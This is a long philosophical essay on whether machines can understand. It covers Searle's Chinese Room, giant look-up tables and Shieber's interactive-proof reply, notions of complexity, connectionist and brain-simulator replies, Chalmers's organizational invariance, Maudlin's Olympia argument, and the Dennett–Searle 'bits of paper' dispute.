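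It is more plausible to treat compactness as evidence of understanding. A small program that converses well must exploit regularities in language and in the world, because it can't store every case. But that doesn't settle whether it understands those regularities. Gauvrit and colleagues think compression is necessary for a mind but not sufficient, since an ordinary image file is compressed too.

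Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, answer Aaronson by distinguishing computing from solving. They describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by using a procedure to combine memorised single-digit products. A child who had memorised all products of two- and three-digit numbers could recall the answer without the procedure. In their view, a giant table likewise computes the replies but doesn't solve the problem of holding a conversation, just as winning the lottery may end someone's money troubles but isn't a way to manage money. They think polynomial efficiency is necessary for consciousness, at least for some problems, but not sufficient, since an ordinary computer easily multiplies ten-digit numbers.

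The lottery is a poor comparison because people can't count on winning it again, whereas a complete table gives a good reply every time. The table differs from the child with the procedure because it works nothing out during the conversation. Block had already given that reason for calling his machine unintelligent, and the word "solve" doesn't add another. Šekrst and Skansi also endorse a claim by the computer scientist Ian Parberry that there is no possible world where computation uses no resources, so the Chinese Room is impossible. But a table requires a world with enough room and time, not resource-free computation.

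### What a short conversation can rule out

Block anticipated the objection that the table would be exponentially large. A defender of the Turing test could define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without exponential resources. Block answered that the defender would then be conceding his point, because the added condition is about what goes on inside the machine.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that the table is logically possible and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a conversation can show whether a machine meets the condition about its insides, given a very weak assumption about physics. He takes the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party becomes convinced of something by asking random questions, with a tiny chance of error.

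Suppose a judge picks k series of remarks at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly to at least three-quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible series, the probability of its doing this well by luck would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge can therefore be almost certain that the machine can handle a large share of the series the judge didn't try.

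A look-up table needs entries for all possible conversations. Shieber sets a limit on its size by estimating how much information the universe could hold. He allows one bit for every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres wide and gets at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so about 670 bits are enough to exceed this limit. Shannon estimated that written English carries about one bit per character. On that estimate, 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

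Even in a minute, the judge can raise any subject, and the table needs entries for all of them. The result also depends on testing the machine repeatedly with random questions, because a small table could pass a single conversation if it happened to contain the right entries.

Shieber's argument would hold even if his estimate of the universe's storage capacity were far too low. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would still need only about 800 words, or four minutes. The argument would fail only in a world with no limit on storage. Block had suggested such a world, writing that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies with the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area, however finely matter divides. For the universe, the limit is about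 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber considers the principle as secure as relativity, which is too confident, since physicists haven't confirmed it by experiment. But nobody has good evidence that matter is infinitely divisible either.

So a machine in our universe that passes enough of these tests is almost certainly not a look-up table. Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's argument, and allows that another argument against the test might succeed. He doesn't try to answer Searle, whose view he regards as an article of faith and "too woolly to argue against". Searle could accept everything Shieber proves, since his operator can follow a compact program too.

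### Finite pages and endless sums

Shieber's result depends on the size of the universe. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to rule out the table with a proof that doesn't. According to Choi's Proposition 1, the part of the rule book that deals with arithmetic must be an algorithm, a general procedure, if the book is finite and passes the Turing test in Chinese. The proof is short:

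1. A questioner can ask in Chinese for the product of any two whole numbers.
2. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, and each pair makes a different question.
3. A table of the answers would need infinitely many entries, each taking up some space.
4. A rule book has finitely many pages, so it can't contain that table.

Each step is correct if the room has to answer every such question, but a Turing test doesn't require that. The test ends after a certain time. If the questioner writes at a limited speed, only finitely many possible arithmetic questions are short enough to ask in that time, and a finite table can list them all.

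The room doesn't need a correct answer to every multiplication question. A person asked to multiply two 100-digit numbers mentally would refuse or get it wrong, so a room that passes for a person can do the same. One stock refusal could cover every product beyond a certain size.

Even with a perfect algorithm, an operator with a finite supply of scratch paper will eventually run out, because longer numbers need longer calculations. Choi measures a system by the length of its fixed program and data and leaves out the working space it uses. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it means that the proposition compares a table in a finite book with an algorithm that has unlimited scratch paper. If both have to fit in a real room, neither can multiply numbers of every size.

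Choi concedes that Block's challenge "appears to survive" if there is a fixed limit on the conversation, but again replies that the table would be physically impossible. A table of 100-word conversations drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The proposition is therefore true of a room that can answer arithmetic questions without limit, but not of every room that passes a Turing test.

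Choi defines knowing a subject as being able to produce an unlimited number of independent correct outputs from a program of fixed length. By this definition, the algorithm knows multiplication and the table doesn't. The definition captures a real difference between the two books, but it can't show that the algorithm understands numbers in Searle's sense, and Choi leaves where intentionality comes from to other work.

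### Three kinds of impossibility

A philosopher may accept all these calculations and still say that they don't matter, because a sufficient condition has to hold in every possible case. Suppose someone claims that four equal sides are sufficient to make a shape a square. A rhombus with sloping sides would refute the claim even if it were larger than the observable universe. Likewise, if good conversation is sufficient for understanding, then anything that converses well must understand, including a table that nobody could ever build.

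How much the table's size matters depends on the sense in which the table is impossible and on how strong a claim it is meant to refute.

Something is *logically* impossible if its description contains a contradiction. A finite book that lists infinitely many separate answers is logically impossible, and Choi's proof relies on this kind of impossibility. A table for an hour's conversation is logically possible, because it is a finite list, however long. The table's size therefore can't be used to defend the claim that good conversation guarantees understanding in every possible case.

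Something is *physically* impossible if the laws of nature or the contents of our universe rule it out. If the estimates are even roughly right, Book A and the one-hour conversation table are both physically impossible. They would then not be counterexamples to a more modest claim, that anything in our universe that passes a long and searching test understands what it says. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who think Turing intended only a claim about the actual world, in which case Block's machine is no counterexample to it. Shieber defends much the same position when he weakens the demand for logical proof. The modest claim could still be false, because a machine might pass without understanding in some other way.

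Something is *practically* impossible if people lack the technology, time or money to make it. Levesque's device with 10²⁰ sums was close to this limit in 2009, but engineers may get past such limits. Practical impossibility helps us judge what is inside today's machines, because if nobody can build a large enough table, a machine that talks well must work in some other way. Practical impossibility has no bearing on whether a table would understand if somebody built one.

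The table is a counterexample only if it doesn't understand, and McDermott also questions whether it lacks understanding. He asks us to grant that a computer program might accurately model a person's thinking, leaving conscious experience aside. Such a program could go through only a finite number of states in an hour. It would almost certainly never return to an earlier state, since it would remember what had happened, so its possible histories would branch like the tree in Block's machine. Automatic rules could then rewrite the program as a table, much as programmers use software to make their programs run faster. McDermott argues that the table would be an "optimized" version of the program and would deserve credit for the same mental states, though it would have a shorter lifespan. He suggests that people think otherwise because they look at the trivial program that searches the table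 instead of the table as a whole.

The rewriting guarantees the same replies, but it doesn't obviously preserve anything else. The program recalls Pradeep, Fred and Michio by the same procedure, whereas the table has separate, unconnected entries for them. Someone who thinks understanding consists partly in such procedures can say that the rewriting removed the understanding. Officially, McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. That is hard to refute, but he gives no strong reason to think the table is intelligent unless you already judge intelligence by replies alone.

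Defenders of strong AI don't have to claim that the table understands, since they can choose a program that fits in a room. They still have to show that this program is sufficient for understanding, and they can't do that by citing the table's size.

Searle can't rely on the table either. Even if a look-up table plainly understands nothing, his verdict has to hold for the compact program too, and he needs a separate argument for that.

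## Whether a more complex mechanism changes the verdict

A program that could hold an open-ended conversation in Chinese and still fit in a room would be far more complex than the look-up table many readers imagine. Some of Searle's critics think this complexity undermines his verdict that nothing in the room understands. But a program can be complex in several senses, some of which have little to do with understanding.

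### Four meanings of "complex"

A system can be complex in its *size*, the number of parts it has or entries it stores. It can have a long *shortest description*, meaning that even the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it is long. The length of that program is the system's Kolmogorov complexity. A system can also have a long *running time*, the number of steps it takes to get from an input to a result. Or it can be complex in its *organisation*, how its parts affect one another.

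Familiar systems rank very differently on the four measures. The conversation table here covers ten questions of 23 characters each, and the figures for the weather and the brain are rough estimates.

| System | Size | Shortest description | Running time | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation table | 10⁸⁰⁰ entries | Short, if a short program generated it | About 2,700 comparisons to find an entry | Entries have no effect on one another |
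| Weather | 10⁴⁴ molecules of air | Very long, since every molecule has its own position and speed | No question to answer | Constant interaction and feedback |
| Mechanical adding machine | Perhaps a few hundred parts | Short | A few steps per column | Each column passes a carry to the next |
| Human brain | 86 billion neurons | Very long | A few hundred firings in a row for a one-second answer | Dense, selective connections that learning alters |

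A large number of parts is not enough for understanding. If it were, the conversation table would have a stronger claim to understanding than a person, because it has far more parts than a brain. And if all the neurons in a brain lost their connections, the brain would have as many neurons as before but no understanding.

A huge table may also have a very short description. Suppose a fluent program is ten million characters long. To describe its whole conversation table, someone can write out the program and add one instruction, to run it on every series of up to ten questions of up to 23 characters and list the replies. If K stands for the length of the shortest description, then

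K(table) ≤ K(program) + K(limits on the conversation) + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction. The total is barely more than ten million characters, although the table has 10⁸⁰⁰ entries.

The same instruction works for a program that answers every message with "Sorry, what do you mean?" Its table has just as many entries as the fluent program's, but nobody would say it understood Chinese because of its size, so size alone can't be what matters.

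The length of the shortest description is no better as a measure of understanding. Suppose someone fills in an n-bit table by tossing coins. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one in a thousand of the possible tables have one. Nearly all random tables are therefore about as complex by this measure as a table of that size can be, yet they produce gibberish. Running time fails too, since a programmer can slow any program by making it count to a trillion before each reply.

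That leaves organisation, the most plausible of the four because the disconnected brain has lost it. But having a lot of organisation isn't enough for understanding. The parts of the atmosphere interact constantly, and storms can sustain themselves for days, yet the weather doesn't understand anything. The adding machine has exactly the organisation that adding requires, and Searle counts it as a clear case of something that understands nothing. A critic who appeals to organisation therefore has to say which kind matters.

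### The argument from mechanism

With "complex" read as a matter of organisation, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Readers judge that nothing in the room understands Chinese while they picture a simple procedure.
2. A system that could hold an open-ended conversation would have a very different organisation.
3. Whether a system understands may depend on its organisation.
4. Therefore the readers' judgement doesn't settle whether such a system would understand.

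This weak conclusion means only that Searle hasn't shown that the system lacks understanding. Many critics want the strong conclusion, that the system *would* understand Chinese. They need a much stronger third line for that, that the organisation required for conversation is sufficient for understanding.

A critic can be right that Searle's readers generalised too quickly and still have no reason to think that any program understands. Similarly, someone who had only seen iron lumps of various sizes sink would be wrong to conclude that iron can't float, because an iron hull does, but the hull is no reason to think that iron in some other shape would be edible. Showing that the readers generalised too quickly is enough to resist Searle's refutation of strong AI, but showing that strong AI is true also requires showing that some program understands.

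According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Shaffer defends something close to the weak conclusion. He thinks the usual versions of the systems reply assume what they need to prove, but a version about what is possible succeeds, because there are possible worlds where understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. Searle could ask what makes understanding emerge in those worlds. If they have special laws that attach understanding to certain programs, then the program and the laws produce it together, but strong AI requires the program to be enough by itself.

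The first line of the argument is also open to challenge. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland thinks that it is a misreading to treat Searle's rule book as a giant look-up table, and that this makes his argument look weaker than it is. Copeland finds the resulting complaint in the philosopher Kim Sterelny: Searle only tells us what we already knew, since nobody believes that a look-up table understands. If Searle's verdict doesn't depend on picturing a table, pointing out that the room can't contain one won't refute it.

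### The operator and the water pipes

Searle would deny that a more complex mechanism changes the verdict. His point, he explains, is that a person could follow any formal principles without understanding anything, not that two machines can give the same answers by working on different principles. A more complicated rule book gives the operator more work, but the symbols are still meaningless shapes to them.

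The operator's report that he understands no Chinese is a good reply to anyone who expects him to start understanding it once the rules become complicated enough. It is much less effective against the systems reply, because he would report this whether or not the system as a whole understood Chinese.

Copeland compares Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the operator doesn't with inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. He adds that having the operator memorise the rule book helps Searle's argument only if we also assume that no part of a person can do something the person can't.

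In his counterexample, some AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. The man watches the formulas come and go on a screen but can't make sense of them, so a part of him can prove theorems that he can't. Searle might insist that the man can now prove them too, even though he denies it, but then Searle would also have to disregard the operator's denial that he understands Chinese.

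Searle could answer that the piece of cortex only produces proofs, which isn't the same as understanding them. Copeland doubts that Searle can save the principle by restricting it to words like "understand". He notes that Searle willingly says that his brain understands English, so Searle can't object that only whole people understand things. Still, Copeland claims only to have found a flaw in the argument, and he agrees with Searle that Schank's program understood nothing.

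The argument from mechanism faces a harder test when the mechanism is very complex. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT posed such a case to Searle, who called it the brain simulator reply. They imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading stories and answering questions about them. If we deny that this program understands the stories, they asked, don't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

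Searle first remarked that this was an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, since he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the simulation with his water pipes, arranged like the brain's synapses. The operator who turns the valves doesn't understand Chinese, he said, and neither do the pipes. If someone claims that the operator and the pipes understand it together, he argued, the operator can do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination instead.

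A reader who judges that the pipes understand nothing can't be relying on the picture of a simple list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the operator is now just helping the machinery along, so the judgement now rests mainly on a general feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives such feelings no weight. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but equally incomprehensible that electrochemical pulses in neurons do.

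Maudlin also uses toothache to explain why the operator's experience is irrelevant. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always produces a toothache. If a man runs it by hand, we wouldn't expect his own tooth to start hurting. If the claim is true, there will be a pain that isn't his. Likewise, running a program could produce an understanding of Chinese that the man running it doesn't have.

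Another reason for Searle's verdict on the pipes is that he thinks the simulation copies the wrong feature of the brain. It reproduces the formal pattern of neuron firings but not the power of real neurons to cause intentional states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. He allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of something else, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Yet he calls water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff" without any experiment. If we don't know what gives neurons this power, it is hard to see how we could know that pipes in the same arrangement lack it.

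### What kind of organisation might matter

Searle's water-pipe example is a reason to doubt that organisation matters, but he hasn't ruled out that it does. His opponents have made several suggestions about what the organisation would have to be.

Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends a computational theory of thought, denies that such a theory implies what he calls a "conversation manual" model of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that passing the Turing test isn't enough, because functionalists care how a system produces its behaviour. Rey sketches a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws deductive and inductive inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world. It translates Chinese sentences into its own internal representations, and translates back when it replies. Rey argues that to explain what this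 system does, we would have to attribute to it the same beliefs and aims that we attribute to an ordinary Chinese speaker.

Searle replies to both halves of this proposal. If the system gets its perceptions from a television camera, he says, the operator just receives more meaningless symbols and doesn't know that they come from a camera. As for explanation, he agrees that we would attribute beliefs to a robot that behaved like a person, but only until we found out that a formal program explained its behaviour, because we would then no longer need the beliefs to explain it.

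That second reply would apply to people too. Neurologists may one day explain everything a person says by tracing the firing of neurons, but we won't then conclude that people have no beliefs, because an explanation in terms of small parts doesn't automatically replace one in terms of beliefs. Rey's proposal also goes some way towards meeting Searle's demand for a reason to credit the system with understanding besides its good answers, since it depends on what goes on inside. But it doesn't give a reason to think that the internal representations mean anything to the system, and Searle denies that they do.

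According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Clark agrees with Searle in *Microcognition* (1991) that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. But he thinks Searle is wrong to extend this verdict to connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. In his view, the brain's important feature is its "variable and flexible substructures", which programs like Schank's lack. Clark calls his position microfunctionalism because it defines mental states by the causal roles of very small parts. He accepts that a system could play the right roles on a large scale and have no conscious experience.

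In a connectionist network, each unit adds up the signals it receives from other units and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. In Copeland's example, a unit has incoming connections of strength 1, 2 and 3. If all three neighbours are on, its total is 6. If the connection of strength 2 is inhibitory, the total is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. Training adjusts these strengths, often over hundreds of rounds, until the network gives the right outputs, including for patterns that weren't in the training examples.

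Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, explains why a more complex mechanism might affect Searle's argument. A traditional program manipulates the same items that are supposed to mean something. It might use the label ELEPHANT for elephants, but APPLE would do just as well if the programmer made the change everywhere. Nothing inside the label connects it with elephants, so the computer can seem to be shuffling empty tokens. In many connectionist networks, by contrast, a pattern of activity across many units represents an elephant. No single unit means anything by itself, and swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would disrupt the rest of the network.

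Chalmers concludes that Searle's argument is less convincing against connectionist networks. Searle observes that manipulating a symbol doesn't give it meaning. A connectionist can accept this about the individual units, since they were never supposed to have meaning, and say that meaning belongs to the larger patterns. Searle would reply that the patterns still result from formal rules. Chalmers answers that the brain also follows rules at the lowest level, the laws of physics, and its states still have meaning.

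Comparing the laws of physics to a program's rules is too quick, because a falling stone obeys those laws without running a program. Searle also attributes understanding to the brain's physical powers, not to any formal rules it follows. But Chalmers's point about levels doesn't depend on this comparison. Whatever gives the brain its understanding, a single neuron doesn't know what an elephant is. So even if each part of a system handles things that are meaningless to it, that doesn't show that the system's larger patterns are meaningless.

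Searle answered connectionism with a variant of the room that he called the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the units in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and he says that the system as a whole has no way to learn the meanings of any Chinese words. Copeland, who imagines them passing green plastic tokens for excitatory signals and red ones for inhibitory signals, objects to two of Searle's inferences. Searle first infers that the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese because nobody in it does, which is the same mistake as in the example of the cleaner and the company. He then infers that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the gym simulating it doesn't.

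Copeland shows that Searle can't take the second of those steps, because Searle himself has always insisted that a simulation may lack the powers of the thing it simulates. A simulated storm can't make anyone wet, but a real one can. So even if the gym understands nothing, it doesn't follow that the network understands nothing. This argument helps supporters of strong AI less than it may seem to, because if understanding is purely a matter of computation, a sufficiently exact simulation of a network that understands must understand as well. Copeland accepts this but doubts that people with tokens could simulate such a network exactly, since it might have as many as 10¹⁵ connections.

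The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that making the gym larger helps Searle. In a 2002 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he expands it to the size of India and has the inhabitants do the processing. He finds it very implausible that their work would produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that made no difference to anyone's own consciousness. But the systems reply doesn't require the understanding to be disembodied, since the people and their tokens would embody it as neurons embody ours. The philosopher David Cole imagines the reverse case, in which each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their activity added up to someone who understood English.

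### Whether the right organisation would be enough

Rey and Clark describe systems that might be better candidates for understanding than Schank's program. The strong conclusion requires showing that the right organisation guarantees a mind, and David Chalmers has made the most systematic attempt to show this. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), he calls a system's abstract pattern of interaction its causal topology. A property is an "organizational invariant" if a system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern, including changes of material.

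Most properties depend on more than a system's causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal ones that interacted in the same pattern, at some point it would stop digesting food. This gives Chalmers an answer to the objection that a simulated rainstorm leaves us dry. It does so because wetness depends on water. If understanding depends only on organisation, a computer with the right organisation will understand, not merely simulate understanding.

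Chalmers allows that giant look-up tables may have no minds, so he doesn't appeal to good conversation as evidence of one. He also doesn't claim that organisation alone fixes everything about a mental state. Knowledge depends partly on what is true in the world, and on some views the content of a belief depends on the believer's surroundings. So even on his theory, organisation might not be enough to make a symbol refer to hamburgers, though it would contribute as much as the brain does for us.

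He defends his claim about minds in two parts. Some mental states, such as learning and believing, he takes to be *defined* by their causal roles, so two systems with the same causal topology will share them if their relations to the world are also suitable. Searle wouldn't accept this definition of belief. For conscious experience, which Chalmers doesn't define by causal role, he offers a thought experiment:

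1. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences.
2. Replace the brain's neurons with chips a few at a time, without changing the pattern of interaction. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but whose experiences differ.
3. Take the one with more neurons, install the other's silicon circuit beside the matching neural one, and add a switch between them.
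4. When someone flips the switch, the system's experience changes, say from red to blue.
5. But nothing else in its processing changes, so it can't notice the difference or report it, even if someone flips the switch back and forth.
6. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the two original systems must have had the same experiences.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already raised a similar case against Searle. If surgeons replaced your neurons with chips that did the same jobs, you would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a patient named Otto has a failing neuron replaced by an artificial one, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room, following a program. As the disease spreads, Searle controls more of Otto's neurons. Otto behaves normally throughout,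 and it is hard to say when his understanding would disappear, or why.

These cases make Searle's position harder to accept, but they don't refute it. In Chalmers's argument, the system can't notice the change because he treats noticing as a causal role. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on biology can say that the experience changes while the system's reports stay the same. That is strange but not contradictory, and if it could happen, we should trust our own reports of experience less than we do.

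Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, also rejects Chalmers's conclusion. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. He thinks this structure depends on real physical dynamics, not just computation. He also closely identifies thinking with feeling, so in his view a system that felt nothing wouldn't understand anything.

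Part of this disagreement is about words. Harnad includes the physical nature of the processes in their "causal structure", while Chalmers leaves it out. Their real disagreement is about whether feeling depends on that physical nature. Harnad can't explain why it should, and he admits that how and why we feel may be an insoluble problem even if he is right. Chalmers relies on the strangeness of the switch. Neither has shown whether the right organisation is enough for understanding, so the strong conclusion remains unproved.

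### Olympia and the idle machinery

Maudlin raises a different difficulty for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough. He doesn't rely on strange materials or on what an operator would say. Instead he asks how little a machine has to *do* in order to run a program. His target is a computational theory of consciousness, and he argues that such a theory can't hold on to all three of these claims:

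- **Sufficiency:** there is some program such that any machine that goes through a certain run of it has a certain experience, such as a toothache, during that run.
- **Necessity:** a machine can have the experience only if it is carrying out a non-trivial computation. One that does the same thing whatever its input doesn't qualify.
- **Supervenience:** the experience a system has during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

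He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs the program in the ordinary way. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each of which stores a binary digit by being full or empty. At each step Klara checks a trough and either fills it, empties it or leaves it alone. She then changes her internal state and moves to another trough.

Maudlin then builds a much simpler machine, Olympia, to repeat one run. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visited them. If Klara returned to a trough, he places another one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm then travels from left to right, filling some troughs with a hose and knocking out the plugs of others with a rod. It makes every change that Klara made, in the same order. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so by the necessity claim Olympia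 can't have a toothache.

Maudlin turns this into a machine that really runs the program by adding a copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara was in at that step. A float in each trough sits at the water level from the original run, and a chain connects it to the block. If the actual level is different, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops. Olympia will therefore respond as the program requires, whatever is in the troughs.

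When the troughs are as they were in the original run, though, no float moves and no copy of Klara turns a gear. All the activity is in the arm and the latches on the floats. The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. If someone disconnects the copies, the arm does exactly the same things, but the machine no longer runs the program, so the necessity claim implies that it has no toothache. The supervenience claim implies that disconnecting the copies can't make a difference, because the physical activity is the same in both cases.

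A tiny change can stop Olympia from running the program. Maudlin imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy. The metal doesn't touch the gears, but it would jam them if the wooden block ever came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Alternatively, the chains might slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. It is hard to believe that a toothache would stop at the moment the chains became that weak.

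Maudlin's Olympia is a sharper version of the earlier puzzle about tables and programs stripped down to what one conversation uses. Running any program depends on what the machine *would* do with other inputs, and he puts everything that handles those inputs into machinery that never moves.

Someone might give up the supervenience claim and say that idle parts can matter. Maudlin replies that this conflicts with how we think about the brain. If two recordings showed exactly the same neurons firing in the same pattern, we would expect the person to have had the same experience both times, even if someone had cut a connection after the first recording that played no part in either. He adds that people who defend computational theories by imagining chips in place of neurons rely on much the same intuition, since they assume that only the pattern of activity matters.

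Chalmers is in a particularly awkward position here, because he needs the idle parts. Searle had argued that under a suitable interpretation even his wall runs the word processor WordStar, which would make the idea of running a program useless. Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if its states would reliably follow the program's rules in every situation the rules cover, including those that never arise. For a system of 1,000 parts with ten possible states each, that means at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions, and there's no reason to think a wall meets them. But the metal strips and rusty chains change whether a machine meets exactly these conditions about what would happen. Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's work with arguments like Searle's about the wall. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers that if only what actually happens matters, every open physical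 system goes through the states of any given program run on a given input.

Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. One could also object that Olympia isn't organised like a brain. Olympia copies a machine that works on one trough at a time, whereas billions of neurons affect one another at once. A theory that required all that interaction during the experience would exclude Olympia, and it would no longer imply that any machine running the program has a mind.

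A computational account of understanding may be easier to defend than one of consciousness, because understanding seems to depend partly on what someone could do, whereas a toothache happens at a particular time. Maudlin grants this but thinks the problem returns when a system exercises its understanding, because Olympia would mean what she writes when the metal strips are out of the way, but would mean nothing by the same words, written in the same way, when the strips are in place.

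This is less absurd than the vanishing toothache. Suppose two pupils recite the same proof from memory, but only one could answer a question about it. We say that this pupil understands the proof, even if the understanding played no part in the recitation. Olympia could likewise have an ability that she doesn't use when the arm does all the work. But supporters of strong AI usually want to say that the system understands the question *as* it answers, and for that the machinery that does the understanding presumably has to be active.

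Maudlin agrees with Searle that having a mind takes more than running a program, though he rejects the Chinese Room as an argument for that conclusion. He doesn't share Searle's verdict on the water pipes. Pulses of water would pass between their parts as signals pass between neurons, and the Olympia thought experiment doesn't rule out a mind in such a system.

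## What phrases such as "slips of paper" leave out

Maudlin allows that water moving through pipes might have a mind, however strange that sounds. Some of Searle's critics think the Chinese Room persuades people mostly through this kind of strangeness, and that Searle creates it by describing the machinery in small, everyday words. Their best-known example is "slips of paper", a phrase Searle didn't use.

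### Who wrote what

In his 1980 answer to the systems reply, Searle wrote "bits of paper". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I* and added a commentary. They wrote that Searle had casually described part of the system as "a few slips of paper", and that this remark showed how his image had blinded him to the realities of the situation.

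Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 29 April 1982. He accused the editors of fabricating a quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it. He said the quotation was "dead opposite" to what he had written. In a note, he inferred from the initials under the commentary that Hofstadter, not Dennett, was responsible.

Dennett answered in The New York Review of Books on 24 June. He admitted the misquotation, called it inadvertent and apologised. He explained that he and Hofstadter had made the mistake once and then quoted their own error four more times. But he denied that it mattered. He said later printings would have the right phrase and nothing else in the commentary would need to change, "not so much as a word or comma".

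The corrected commentary quotes "bits of paper" five times. The sentences around the phrase still make sense, but the accusation is weaker. "A few" implies a very small number, so anyone who thought the rule book was a few slips of paper would be badly wrong about its size. "Bits" makes the paper sound trivial without indicating how much of it there is. Searle had good reason to complain, because the misquotation attributed to him a mistake about size that he hadn't made.

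Searle overstated his own case too. He claimed that his summary of the systems reply, a page earlier, made it clear that the program would take up a very large number of bits of paper. The ledger, data banks and scratch paper in that summary are more than a few slips, but they might fit on a big desk. Hofstadter and Dennett thought the program would fill millions or even billions of densely covered pages. A billion pages would fill two million 500-page ledgers, which few readers would guess from the word "ledger".

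### What Searle wanted the phrase to do

In a letter that Dennett quotes, Searle explains that paper adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain, however big the program is. He used the phrase "bits of paper" to remind readers of this.

Dennett thought this missed the point of the systems reply. Its proponents claim that the whole system has powers the man lacks, not that the paper gives his brain new powers. The phrase "a person and bits of paper" makes the system sound like hardly more than a person. Dennett suggested that readers instead try "the conjunction of a person and the Library of Congress with its attendant staff", which might make it easier to believe that the larger system can do things none of its parts can.

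Dennett made a similar point about verbs. He had said earlier that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't". Dennett replied that the example depends on the word "digest". We wouldn't say that a stomach eats pizza, and no part of a person enjoys it. This is a good reply to Searle's example, but it doesn't show whether "understand" is like "digest" or like "enjoy". Even if only whole systems can understand things, the room might still be a whole system that doesn't understand Chinese.

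Searle answered that he had never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack. He argued instead that neither the man nor the system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. If that is right, changing "bits of paper" to something grander makes no difference.

But Searle still needs to show that the system can't attach meanings. To do so in the review, he again relies on the man who memorises the rule book. Dennett was criticising how this kind of story is presented, so Searle can't dismiss the complaint so easily.

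Hofstadter and Dennett also explain why the operator would remain ignorant even if the system understood. In their example, a Sigma-5 computer runs a program that makes it behave exactly like a PDP-10, and its users may never notice. Programmers usually keep the two levels sealed off, and Searle's operator is sealed off from the Chinese conversation in the same way. Someone who really learns Chinese is different, they argue, because the language becomes part of the person's own stock of concepts instead of running on top of English as a set of rules. Their explanation doesn't give us a reason to think that anything at the upper level understands, since an imitation PDP-10 understands no more than a real one.

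### A simple program and a hard one

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in his 1980 comment on Searle's paper. An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuitive judgement, often by telling several versions of one story. Dennett liked using them himself. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he wrote that they direct attention to the important features of a case and away from details that are hard to follow, and that there's nothing wrong with this in principle. He objected to Searle's because he thought it directed attention away from the details that mattered.

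The commentary in *The Mind's I* describes how this is supposed to happen:

1. Searle invites readers to imagine carrying out an existing program by hand. The program can answer a limited range of questions on a few subjects.
2. Readers notice that they could do this without understanding any Chinese.
3. Searle then replaces the program with one whose answers pass for a native speaker's, but leaves the readers in the same chair with the same kind of work.
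4. Readers carry their first judgement over to the new program, although it would have to be enormously more complex.
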